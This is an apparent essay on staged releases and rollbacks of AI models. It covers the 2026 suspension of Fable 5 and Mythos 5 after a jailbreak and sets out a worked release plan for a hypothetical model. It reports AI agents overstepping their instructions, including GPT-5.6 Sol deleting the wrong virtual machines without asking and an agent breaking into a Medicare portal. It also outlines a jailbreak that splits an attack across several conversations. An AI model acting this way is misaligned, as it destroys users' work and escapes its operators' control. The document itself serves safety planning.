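Copying orders back doesn't help if the old program can't read them. Sandeep Pokkunuri, an engineer at AWS, writes that when Amazon's teams can't roll back, the most common reason is a change in how software stores or exchanges data. Suppose a new version starts compressing the files it saves. The old version can't decompress them, so rolling back after the first compressed file is saved causes new errors.

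Amazon splits such a change into two updates. Say a service stores its records in XML and the engineers want to switch to JSON, another data format. After the first update, every server can read both formats but still writes XML. After the second, the servers write JSON. If the second update goes wrong, the engineers can return to the first, which reads both formats, but not to the original version, which reads only XML. So they usually wait a few days between the updates, and Pokkunuri also checks that every server has received the first one before starting the second.

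Even a small edit can break compatibility between versions. In one of Pokkunuri's examples, two servers signal each other every five seconds to show that they are still running. An engineer changes the interval to ten seconds, and any server with the old version treats its partner as failed and closes the connection. Amazon therefore tests the rollback as well as the update. Engineers update half of a test group, let both versions run together, finish the update and then reverse it in the same way. They had missed this type of fault in an earlier test setup because it had only one server per service, so the two versions never ran side by side.

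Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems*, studied how often such mismatches cause trouble. They collected 123 upgrade failures from the public bug reports of eight widely used open-source systems, including the database Cassandra and the file system HDFS. They counted only failures caused by upgrading, not ordinary bugs in the new version. At least two people examined each case.

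About two thirds of the upgrade failures occurred because two versions used different data formats or interpreted the same data differently. The data was in storage in 60% of those cases and in messages between servers in the rest. Upgrade failures were unusually severe, with 67% affecting all or most users, compared with 24% of failures in an earlier study of similar systems. Users or operators found 63% of the upgrade failures only after the new version's release.

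Twenty of the 123 failures lost or corrupted data, and rolling back may not repair that damage. In one HDFS case, the new version skipped part of the file index saved by the old version, then saved its own incomplete index. The system failed the next time it loaded that index, and all the files were lost.

Zhang and colleagues point out that some operators may have solved their problem by returning to the old version and never reported it, so their sample probably underrepresents failures that a rollback fixes easily. Testing could catch many of the faults they did study, since nearly 90% required no special timing and none needed more than three servers to reproduce.

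Five years later, *UpFuzz* (Han, P C and colleagues, 2026) reported 15 more data-format bugs, found with an automated tool, in current versions of Cassandra, HDFS and HBase. Six crashed the whole cluster and four lost or corrupted data. The paper also puts the 2024 CrowdStrike crash and the 2025 Google Cloud outage in this category.

Language models have a milder version of the problem. An older model can read whatever a newer one wrote but may not be able to continue the work. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* describes that model as able to work on its own for several days. If the developer withdraws it on the second day, an older model might take over the notes and half-written code but fail to finish the task. A developer can test this before release by interrupting long tasks and giving them to the fallback model.

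### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners on Tuesday, June 9, 2026. That week, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak in Fable 5 and told Anthropic. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on a call about another subject, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). The officials urged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day.

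Accounts of Friday differ. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a government official said the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 pm Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and cited a national security threat without explaining it. Anthropic received an export control directive at 5:21 pm, and users lost access at about 10 pm, less than five hours later.

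The directive barred foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the US or working for Anthropic. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore suspended both models for everyone.

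The suspension soon reached people who had never dealt with Anthropic directly. AWS cut off access in all regions at Anthropic's request, according to a copy of its notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). GitHub (2026) removed Fable 5 from every version of its Copilot assistant the same day. APIYI (2026), which resells access to models, posted a notice at 10:25 pm Eastern time, and its customers' requests for Fable 5 returned an error message. Customers normally have much longer to prepare for a model's removal, and AWS gives Fable 5 an end-of-life date no earlier than June 2027.

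Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to search their software for hidden uses of the models, such as a setting that automatically selects the newest one. The law firm also warned against switching to another model without checking whether contracts, data rules or industry regulations required a review first. These checks are hard to do well in a hurry, so a company should choose and approve a substitute while the first model is still working.

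### The government's concern and Anthropic's reply

The administration feared that hostile actors could get past Fable 5's safeguards and use the underlying model's hacking abilities. An official told Axios that the government didn't consider other companies' models national security threats because they weren't as capable as Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have come if the company had fixed the problem or paused access.

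Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as narrow. According to the company, it amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws, and it turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic argued that withdrawing a model used by hundreds of millions of people for this reason would halt all new frontier releases if the same standard were applied to everyone.

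Anthropic's later tests support its view of the specific finding. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 100 experts in cybersecurity and technology policy signed an open letter about the order. It also quoted people who thought Anthropic might have been reckless to release Fable 5.

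These tests don't fully address the government's concern, because they compare only what the models did in Amazon's report. An attacker who got past Fable 5's safeguards more thoroughly could reach abilities that Haiku doesn't have. But Anthropic said no tester had found a jailbreak that broad, and the government gave no details of its concern in its letter. On the public evidence, the finding justified an urgent repair, but the case for withdrawing the model from everyone was weak.

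The two sides had no agreed scale for judging how bad a jailbreak is. A migration team has one for faults, such as AWS's rule about critical faults that affect the whole system. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much they add to what an attacker can already do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much effort it takes to turn them into an attack, and how easily people can find them. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. For the worst cases, Anthropic promises to begin deploying protections as soon as it confirms the severity. The proposal doesn't yet include the score at which Anthropic would withdraw a model, which is what a release manager most needs.

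### How the models came back

On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic described them as organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure" (Fatimah, 2026, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* noted that the government's letter didn't mention Fable 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to change the list of partners or bring back the licensing requirement, according to The State of AI.

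The government withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, about 19 days after users lost it. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found it working on AWS's platform that day. Vetted organisations regained access first and the public afterwards, as in the original release.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also promised to give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to report significant jailbreaks quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. Customers got back a slightly different product, since the new classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Within days, some users complained that the model had become worse and refused basic biology questions, according to *Fable's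 Return and Fallout*.

### Fast, but not precise

The case is good evidence that a developer can withdraw a hosted model worldwide in an evening, even when other companies sell access to it. The technical work may have taken much less than five hours, since Anthropic was still negotiating for part of that time. Restoring access took far longer because Anthropic had to build a new safeguard and get the government's agreement. Release managers should therefore allow hours for withdrawing a model and weeks for restoring it.

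Anthropic had several ways to restrict Fable 5 without removing it. Its classifiers could already send a suspicious request to Opus 4.8, and the company kept a separate list of partners for Mythos 5. Neither control could carry out an order based on nationality. A migration team that uses a canary can often send one group of users back to the old system and leave everyone else on the new one, but Anthropic couldn't tell which users the order covered.

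A developer can prepare finer controls before release, such as a separate switch for each country, type of customer, product surface and dangerous function. The function switches are probably the most useful. If Anthropic could have sent every request about software security to an older model within an hour, it could have offered the government an option at 1 pm that left most customers unaffected. The government might still have refused, and such a broad switch would also have blocked many defenders.

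Checking every user's nationality is harder to justify, because it would mean collecting identity documents from hundreds of millions of people to prepare for an order that may never come again. The check makes more sense for the small groups with access to restricted functions, whose identities the developer has to verify anyway.

### What withdrawal can't undo

Withdrawing a model reliably ends new use through the developer's service. Safeguard settings are also easy to reverse, because the developer can tighten or loosen a classifier without changing the model. Most other effects of a release remain after the model is withdrawn.

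Users keep the answers they have already received. If a criminal got working attack code from Fable 5 on June 10, the suspension on June 12 didn't delete it. The wholesaler can copy the 60 orders back from its cloud database, but a developer can't retrieve answers from users' computers. Anthropic still keeps conversations with Fable 5 for 30 days, so investigators could search them for earlier uses of a newly discovered jailbreak and warn the likely victims. A rollback plan for a model should include that search, starting the same day, before the oldest records expire.

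After a rollback, a model's discoveries last even longer than files. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described how Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK that effectively halved its key strength. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers couldn't forge. Its designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com, and no one was harmed because nobody had deployed it. If banks had been using HAWK, taking Mythos Preview offline wouldn't have protected them. They would have had to replace the signatures, and anyone who had read the attack could have used it in the meantime.

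A company that withdraws a model from customers because of its risks can normally keep running it internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards. The June directive was unusual in also covering some of Anthropic's own staff. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was an internal one. The rollback plan should therefore include a separate decision about internal use, particularly if the fault lies in the model's behaviour and not in what customers do with it.

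Customers also come to depend on a model. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested. Some had built their work around the older model, and others had become attached to its warm manner, although OpenAI had had to withdraw an excessively flattering version that April. Within days, the company brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that suddenly removing models people relied on had been a mistake.

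OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o because it had a newer model, so it lost little by giving in to the protests. A developer that withdrew a popular model for safety reasons would face much the same pressure, and the pressure would be stronger the longer people had used the model. This is a practical argument for long hold times while a wave is still small, for telling users in advance that the developer may withdraw a new model at short notice, and for letting them keep copies of their work in a form that other models can use.

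### Whether the older model is safer

A migration team can usually trust the old system because it did the job the week before. An older AI model is also more familiar than its replacement, and rolling back works well when the update introduced the fault. This worked in April 2025 because the previous version of GPT-4o didn't have the update's exaggerated flattery. In other cases, the older model is weaker at hacking but also easier to misuse or worse at following instructions.

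If OpenAI had to withdraw GPT-6 Astra, the obvious replacement would be GPT-5.6 Sol, which is much less capable of attacking browsers and operating systems. But in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused fewer cybersecurity jailbreaks than Astra and often attacked decoy systems, which Astra never did. Rolling back would make sense if criminals had found a reliable way to get zero-day attacks from Astra, but it could make things worse if the problem was agents that exceed their instructions.

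The Fable 5 case has a similar complication, because requests blocked by the new classifier go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. If those answers were dangerous, this fallback doesn't reliably prevent them. Anthropic maintains that they were routine, in which case the suspension had little to prevent. The fallback does protect against a worse outcome, in which a more thorough jailbreak of Fable 5 releases abilities that Opus 4.8 lacks.

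A rollback can also weaken monitoring. In Copilot, GitHub let Anthropic keep Fable 5 conversations for up to 30 days to look for misuse, while the other Claude models were covered by an agreement to keep no conversations. When customers switched to Opus 4.8 in June, Anthropic therefore couldn't examine their conversations with that model later. Reduced monitoring may be reasonable for a weaker model, but a release manager should choose it deliberately.

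The fallback also has to be available when the team needs it. In June, APIYI suggested Claude Sonnet 4.6 as an alternative to Fable 5. On July 31, in *Upcoming August 2026 model deprecations in GitHub Copilot*, GitHub (2026) gave most users a month's notice that it would retire Sonnet 4.6 and three other Claude models. A developer shouldn't retire the fallback while the new model is still on trial, just as a wholesaler wouldn't wipe its old servers while it might still need them. The developer also needs enough computing capacity to serve everyone with the older model at once.

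Customers should also choose their own fallback. Gartner, a research and advisory firm, told companies after the suspension not to rely on Anthropic's automatic switch to an older model, and to choose a fallback based on the risk of each task. For a program that summarises meetings, almost any model will do. A hospital that has tested one model for sorting patients' messages may be safer if the program stops and a nurse takes over.

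### Publishing the weights

A developer that has published a model's weights can delete the download page, change the licence or publish a corrected version. Careful users may switch to the new version, but anyone who wants to misuse the model will keep the copy they have. Publication is therefore the point of no return in a model release, and a developer can also reach that point without choosing to if someone steals the weights.

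Moonshot, a Chinese developer, could no longer roll back Kimi K3.1 Pro once it published the weights on November 4, 2026. It had first offered the model as a hosted service on October 23, which gave it 12 days to change the safeguards or withdraw the model. That was about as long as OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6, but OpenAI could still correct GPT-5.6 afterwards. It was also much shorter than the 72 days Anthropic took to find its false police tip.

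Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. This precaution suits open weights because it still applies to downloaded copies of the model, which a classifier on the developer's server doesn't cover. It is therefore more durable than most safeguards, although a skilled user can reverse it by training the model on similar material.

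The effect was also modest. The previous Kimi model had scored 33% on the same test, so the new one was still far better at hacking after the removal, probably because much of the skill comes from being good at programming, which Moonshot had good reason to improve. By December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* If someone now finds a serious danger in the model, Moonshot can do little more than warn people.

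Some customers see this permanence as an advantage. A government order can't cut off a company's access to a model if the company runs downloaded weights on its own computers, and the suspension of Fable 5 gave companies outside the US a good reason to want that security. Providing it doesn't require publishing a model's weights within days of its launch. A developer can give publication its own go/no-go gate and hold the weights back until it has read the logs from the hosted service and slower harms have had time to appear. The criteria at that gate should assume that later fixes won't reach the people most likely to misuse the model.

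## A worked release plan for a hypothetical model

Suppose a developer wants to release an AI model, Larch 2, to replace its current model, Larch 1. Both models are invented and the numbers in the plan are illustrative, so a real developer would have to set its own.

In tests, Larch 2 came close to the developer's capability threshold for cybersecurity. Its scores were still rising when the testers ran out of token budget, so the developer can't rule out that attackers would draw stronger performance from it. The developer therefore applies the safeguards it would require above the threshold, much as OpenAI did internally with GPT-6 Astra in August 2026. The public version of Larch 2 sends requests for hacking help to Larch 1, and only vetted defenders can use Larch 2's full functions.

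The developer wrote and dated its criteria before it ran those tests. It assigns each task in the plan to a named person because AWS advises against assigning tasks to teams. Those people walk through the plan together at least twice before each wave, with the last walkthrough two or three days before the wave starts.

In the tables, "Migration" marks an entry taken unchanged from cloud migration or ordinary software rollout, "Changed" marks one adapted from them, and "New" marks one with no real counterpart in either.

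### Wave 1: limited internal use

The first users are 200 of the developer's own staff, who give Larch 2 about 10,000 tasks a day. The main danger is the model's own behaviour. The developer defines serious overreach as roughly the behaviour that OpenAI's monitor grades as severity 3, such as deleting stored data without permission.

| Part | Plan | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Entry criteria | Dangerous-capability tests complete and weights encrypted. In a replay of 50,000 old tasks, serious overreach is below 0.1% and not significantly more common than with Larch 1. | Changed |
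| Hold time | At least 28 days, and until monitors have screened every log and people have read a sample. | Changed |
| Signals watched | Serious overreach, searches for passwords, contact with outside systems. | New |
| Stop triggers | Any break-in to an outside system, or a weekly count of serious overreach so far above Larch 1's that chance would explain it less than 1 time in 100. | New |
| Decider | The chief executive can say go. The head of safety can say hold. | Changed |
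| Rollback | Stop all tasks and return staff to Larch 1 within 15 minutes. List everything the agents changed within 3 days. | Changed |

### Wave 2: 20 vetted organisations

Ten of the organisations are security teams with access to the full hacking functions. The other ten are ordinary companies that test the public version, so that the developer learns how often its safeguards block harmless work. Together they run 200,000 tasks a day.

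| Part | Plan | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Entry criteria | Each organisation has passed vetting, named its users and agreed not to share access. | New |
| Hold time | At least 21 days, and longer if defenders find flaws much faster than software owners can patch them. | Changed |
| Signals watched | Harmless requests blocked, flaws patched, logins from unexpected places. | New |
| Stop triggers | A stolen account, or hacking outside the agreed scope. | New |
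| Decider | As in wave 1. | Changed |
| Rollback | Cut off one organisation within 10 minutes or all 20 within an hour. Search their logs the same day. | Changed |

A US developer could also use the first two waves for the government's voluntary review.

### Wave 3: 5% of paying developers

The company gives Larch 2 to 10,000 of its 200,000 paying developers, chosen at random, and keeps the rest on Larch 1 for comparison. Together, the chosen developers run 500,000 tasks a day. They may not yet offer Larch 2 to their own customers.

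| Part | Plan | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Entry criteria | Larch 2 has handled twice the expected traffic in a load test, and engineers have rehearsed the rollback in the past 30 days. | Migration |
| Hold time | At least 14 days, with at least 1,000 uses of each tool. | Migration |
| Signals watched | Response times, errors and complaints, compared with the other 95%. | Migration |
| Stop triggers | A median response time 50% above Larch 1's for 10 minutes, or twice its error rate. | Migration |
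| Decider | As in wave 1, but the monitoring system can start a rollback by itself. | Changed |
| Rollback | Send new tasks to Larch 1 within 15 minutes and let running tasks finish. | Migration |

All five entries marked "Migration" are in this wave, which mostly tests whether the service works.

### Wave 4: all paying customers

Five million customers now run 20 million tasks a day, some of them through cloud resellers and other companies' products. The developer has vetted few of these customers, so the plan rates jailbreaks on Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4, according to IT Brief New Zealand. The plan adds its own thresholds for restricting or withdrawing the model.

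| Part | Plan | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Entry criteria | Outside testers have attacked the public version for 1,000 hours and found no jailbreak at level 3 or 4. | New |
| Hold time | At least 30 days, to include customers' month-end work, and until the log review is complete. | Changed |
| Signals watched | Jailbreak reports, accounts opened in bulk, misuse through resellers. | New |
| Stop triggers | A jailbreak at level 3 (restrict the function) or level 4 (withdraw the model). | New |
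| Decider | The chief executive can say go. The head of safety or the board's safety committee can say hold. | Changed |
| Rollback | Send all security requests to Larch 1 within an hour, or withdraw Larch 2 everywhere, including from resellers, within 4 hours. | Changed |

### Wave 5: the general public

About 100 million people can now use Larch 2, and they give it 100 million tasks a day. The developer starts with strict classifiers, and loosening one needs its own go/no-go decision. Axios reported that Anthropic was also "deliberately more conservative" when it launched Fable 5, and expected to divert fewer harmless requests as testing continued.

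| Part | Plan | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Entry criteria | The developer has enough computing capacity to return everyone to Larch 1, and an agreed contact at each national cybersecurity agency. | Changed |
| Hold time | Close watch for 90 days, during which Larch 1 stays available. Monitoring continues for as long as Larch 2 is on sale. | Changed |
| Signals watched | As in wave 4, plus reports from police, security firms and victims. | New |
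| Stop triggers | As in wave 4. | New |
| Decider | For the launch, as in wave 4. Afterwards the safety lead on duty can restrict or withdraw the model, but only the chief executive and head of safety together can restore it. | Changed |
| Rollback | Check that the jailbreak fails on Larch 1, then reroute security requests within an hour. Search the logs the same day and warn likely victims within 72 hours. | New |

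### What the schedule costs

The first four waves take at least 93 days, 65 of them after the first outsiders get access. Those 65 days are five times as long as the GPT-5.6 preview and close to the gap between the releases of Mythos Preview and Fable 5.

A developer with a rival close behind might find 65 days too long. It would be most tempted to cut the 30 days of wave 4, but those days are its first chance to see how a large unvetted group uses the model. The developer could save time more safely by reading logs faster, or by having the testers do their 1,000 hours of attacks during wave 2.

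*Governed Capability Evolution* reports a small experiment on this trade-off, in which a simulated robot arm went through six rounds of upgrades. When new versions simply replaced old ones, the robot completed 72.9% of its tasks, but by the last round 60% of activations were unsafe. With staged checks, it completed 67.4%, and no unsafe version went live. This result supports accepting some loss of performance for safety, although the simulation did not include anyone trying to misuse the robot.

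### Fault one: response times double in wave 3

On the second Monday of wave 3, Larch 2's median response time rises from 4 seconds to 8. Developers on Larch 1 see no change, so the network probably isn't the cause. After 10 minutes the monitoring system starts the rollback, and within another 15 minutes all new tasks go to Larch 1. At the wave's average rate, about 8,700 tasks start on Larch 2 in those 25 minutes, and the other 190,000 developers don't notice anything.

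The cause is Larch 2's cybersecurity safeguards, which have the same two-stage design that SC Media describes for Fable 5's. A quick check screens the model's internal activity, and a slower classifier then examines whatever the check flags. The check flagged 1% of requests in the load test, but real developers' code triggers it four times as often, so requests are queuing for the slower classifier.

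The plan doesn't allow engineers to switch off that classifier. Doing so would restore the old speed in a minute, but it would remove a safeguard to save people four seconds. Instead, engineers have to add capacity, repeat the load test with more realistic requests and start the 14 days again.

Rollback recovers nearly everything here. The slow tasks still finish, nobody loses data, and the logs from the first week remain useful as evidence about the model's behaviour.

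### Fault two: Larch 2 exceeds its instructions

The replay before wave 1 produced weak evidence of this fault. Monitors flagged serious overreach in 30 of 50,000 tasks for Larch 1 and 39 for Larch 2. If the two models were equally prone to serious overreach, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about one time in six, so Larch 2 met the criterion.

In the first week of internal use, staff give 70,000 tasks to Larch 2. At Larch 1's rate of 0.06%, monitors would flag about 42 of them, but they flag 63. If the rate had not changed, a count that high would occur by chance less than once in 500 such weeks. The developer stops the wave on day 7, before any customer has used the model.

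Rollback returns the staff to Larch 1 within 15 minutes, but engineers still have to deal with the 63 actions one by one. Suppose that 40 of the actions changed or deleted files, which the engineers can restore from backups, and that 15 used passwords, which the security team can replace. The other eight destroyed unsaved work that can't be recovered.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a similar loss. A user told GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines. When it couldn't find them, it chose three others without asking, stopped programs running on them and removed working files. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be lost.

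OpenAI had expected this kind of overreach. GPT-5.6 Sol took severity 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5 in a replay and again in internal use. OpenAI released the model anyway, noting that the absolute rates remained low, and advised users to supervise its coding work, especially on long tasks. Larch 2's rate of 0.09% is also low, and is below the plan's ceiling of 0.1%.

The plan stops Larch 2 because small increases add up. When OpenAI simulated internal coding work, it found GPT-5.5 more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. Three successive increases of 50% would more than triple the rate, and each could look tolerable next to the model before it. Comparing each model with its predecessor catches this early, while the ceiling limits the total. The rule could also hold back a model that is better in every other way, so a developer that wants to allow exceptions should write them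 down before it sees the scores.

One quick fix is to add standing instructions about when the model must ask permission. In OpenAI's deliberately difficult workplace tests, such instructions reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%. They lowered GPT-6 Astra's rate only from 3.4% to 3.0%, but OpenAI had already trained Astra to be more careful. Larch 2's developer could try the instructions first and retrain the model if they don't help enough. Either way, it has to repeat the replay and restart the 28 days.

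### Fault three: misuse after public release

Twelve days after the public launch, a researcher reports a jailbreak that splits an attack into harmless-looking steps and spreads them over several conversations. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes this method, because a classifier that reads one conversation at a time can miss it.

No gate caught the jailbreak, although outside testers had spent 1,000 hours looking for one. Anthropic had a similar experience with Fable 5. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that more than 1,000 hours of testing found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works for many kinds of request. Amazon's researchers found a narrower one within days of the launch.

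Larch 2's safety team reproduces the jailbreak within an hour and scores it at level 3. The team checks that Larch 1 refuses the same requests and, an hour later, sends all security questions to Larch 1. Larch 2 continues to handle everything else. Engineers write a new classifier, try it on 1% of traffic for a few minutes, and retest the jailbreak before they let Larch 2 answer security questions again. A developer needs staff on call to do this at any hour. OpenAI, for example, runs a 24-hour response programme for newly found jailbreaks.

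The log search shows that people first used the method on day 3, so it worked for nine days. In that time 400 accounts tried it, and 31 obtained working attack code. The true number could be higher, because the developer has agreed not to keep some business customers' conversations.

Rollback stops further use but can't retrieve the attack code. The developer can close the accounts, tell the police and warn the owners of the vulnerable software. The best protection against those 31 attacks comes from wave 2. If defenders had already found and patched 12 of the flaws, 12 of the attacks would fail on any computer with the update.

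A longer wave 4 might have revealed the jailbreak while the model had five million users instead of 100 million, but only if someone had tried it and the developer had noticed. The developer could make both more likely by paying for jailbreak reports during wave 4.

### What a reviewer can check from documents

An outsider with no access to Larch 2 could still learn a good deal from the developer's records.

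| Check | Where to look | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Did the criteria come before the results? | Dated versions of the plan, and the dates of the first tests | Limits without dates, or changes after the first scores |
| Has any gate ever returned a no-go? | Decision logs for this release and earlier ones | Years of releases with no stop, hold or failed criterion |
| Has the team rehearsed the rollback? | The rehearsal record | Target times but no actual times |
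| Did each stop trigger that fired lead to a stop? | Alerts, set beside the decision log | An alert with no decision after it |
| Did testers examine the version that users received? | Version numbers in test reports and release notes | Tests of an earlier version that nobody repeated |
| Who decided, and who objected? | Minutes of the go/no-go meetings | A committee's name in place of a person's |
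| How long did incidents go unnoticed? | The incident log | A disclosure date without the date of the incident |

Readers can already try some of these checks on published documents. OpenAI registered its forecasts of GPT-5.4's misbehaviour in advance, so it couldn't adjust them to fit the results. Astra's system card introduces three biology tests for the Critical level, with limits that OpenAI based on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra reached none of the limits, but the card doesn't date them, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI set them before it saw the scores.

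A developer can keep its criteria private and still prove when it wrote them. It could give an auditor a sealed copy or publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the document that would no longer match if anyone edited the text.

A no-go decision, such as OpenAI's on GPT-6.1 Astra, is good evidence that a gate works. A lack of no-go decisions is harder to interpret, because a careful team may fix problems before the meeting. If so, the log should include failed criteria and postponed dates, as it would for Larch 2 after fault two.

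The rehearsal record needs actual times because a rollback can fail or take longer than planned. In the robot experiment, rollback succeeded in only 79.8% of cases where a new version's behaviour drifted after activation. AWS's template has columns for planned and actual times for the cutover but not for the rollback, so a team that uses it should add them.

Reviewers should also save a copy of each document on the day of release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists corrections made two days after publication, including figures labelled "Mythos" that should have read "Fable". OpenAI removed a comparison chart from Astra's card six days after launch, to reduce confusion, and later corrected health scores that came from a misconfigured test. Both companies disclosed these changes, but readers can't see the removed chart in a change log.

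Complete records can still be wrong, as TSB's board found when it relied on its supplier's assurances. So a reviewer should compare the developer's account with documents that other people wrote, such as an outside tester's report, a reseller's notice to customers or a victim's own timeline. If the developer restricted the model at noon according to Larch 2's log but at 6 pm according to a reseller's notice, the reviewer should ask about the difference.
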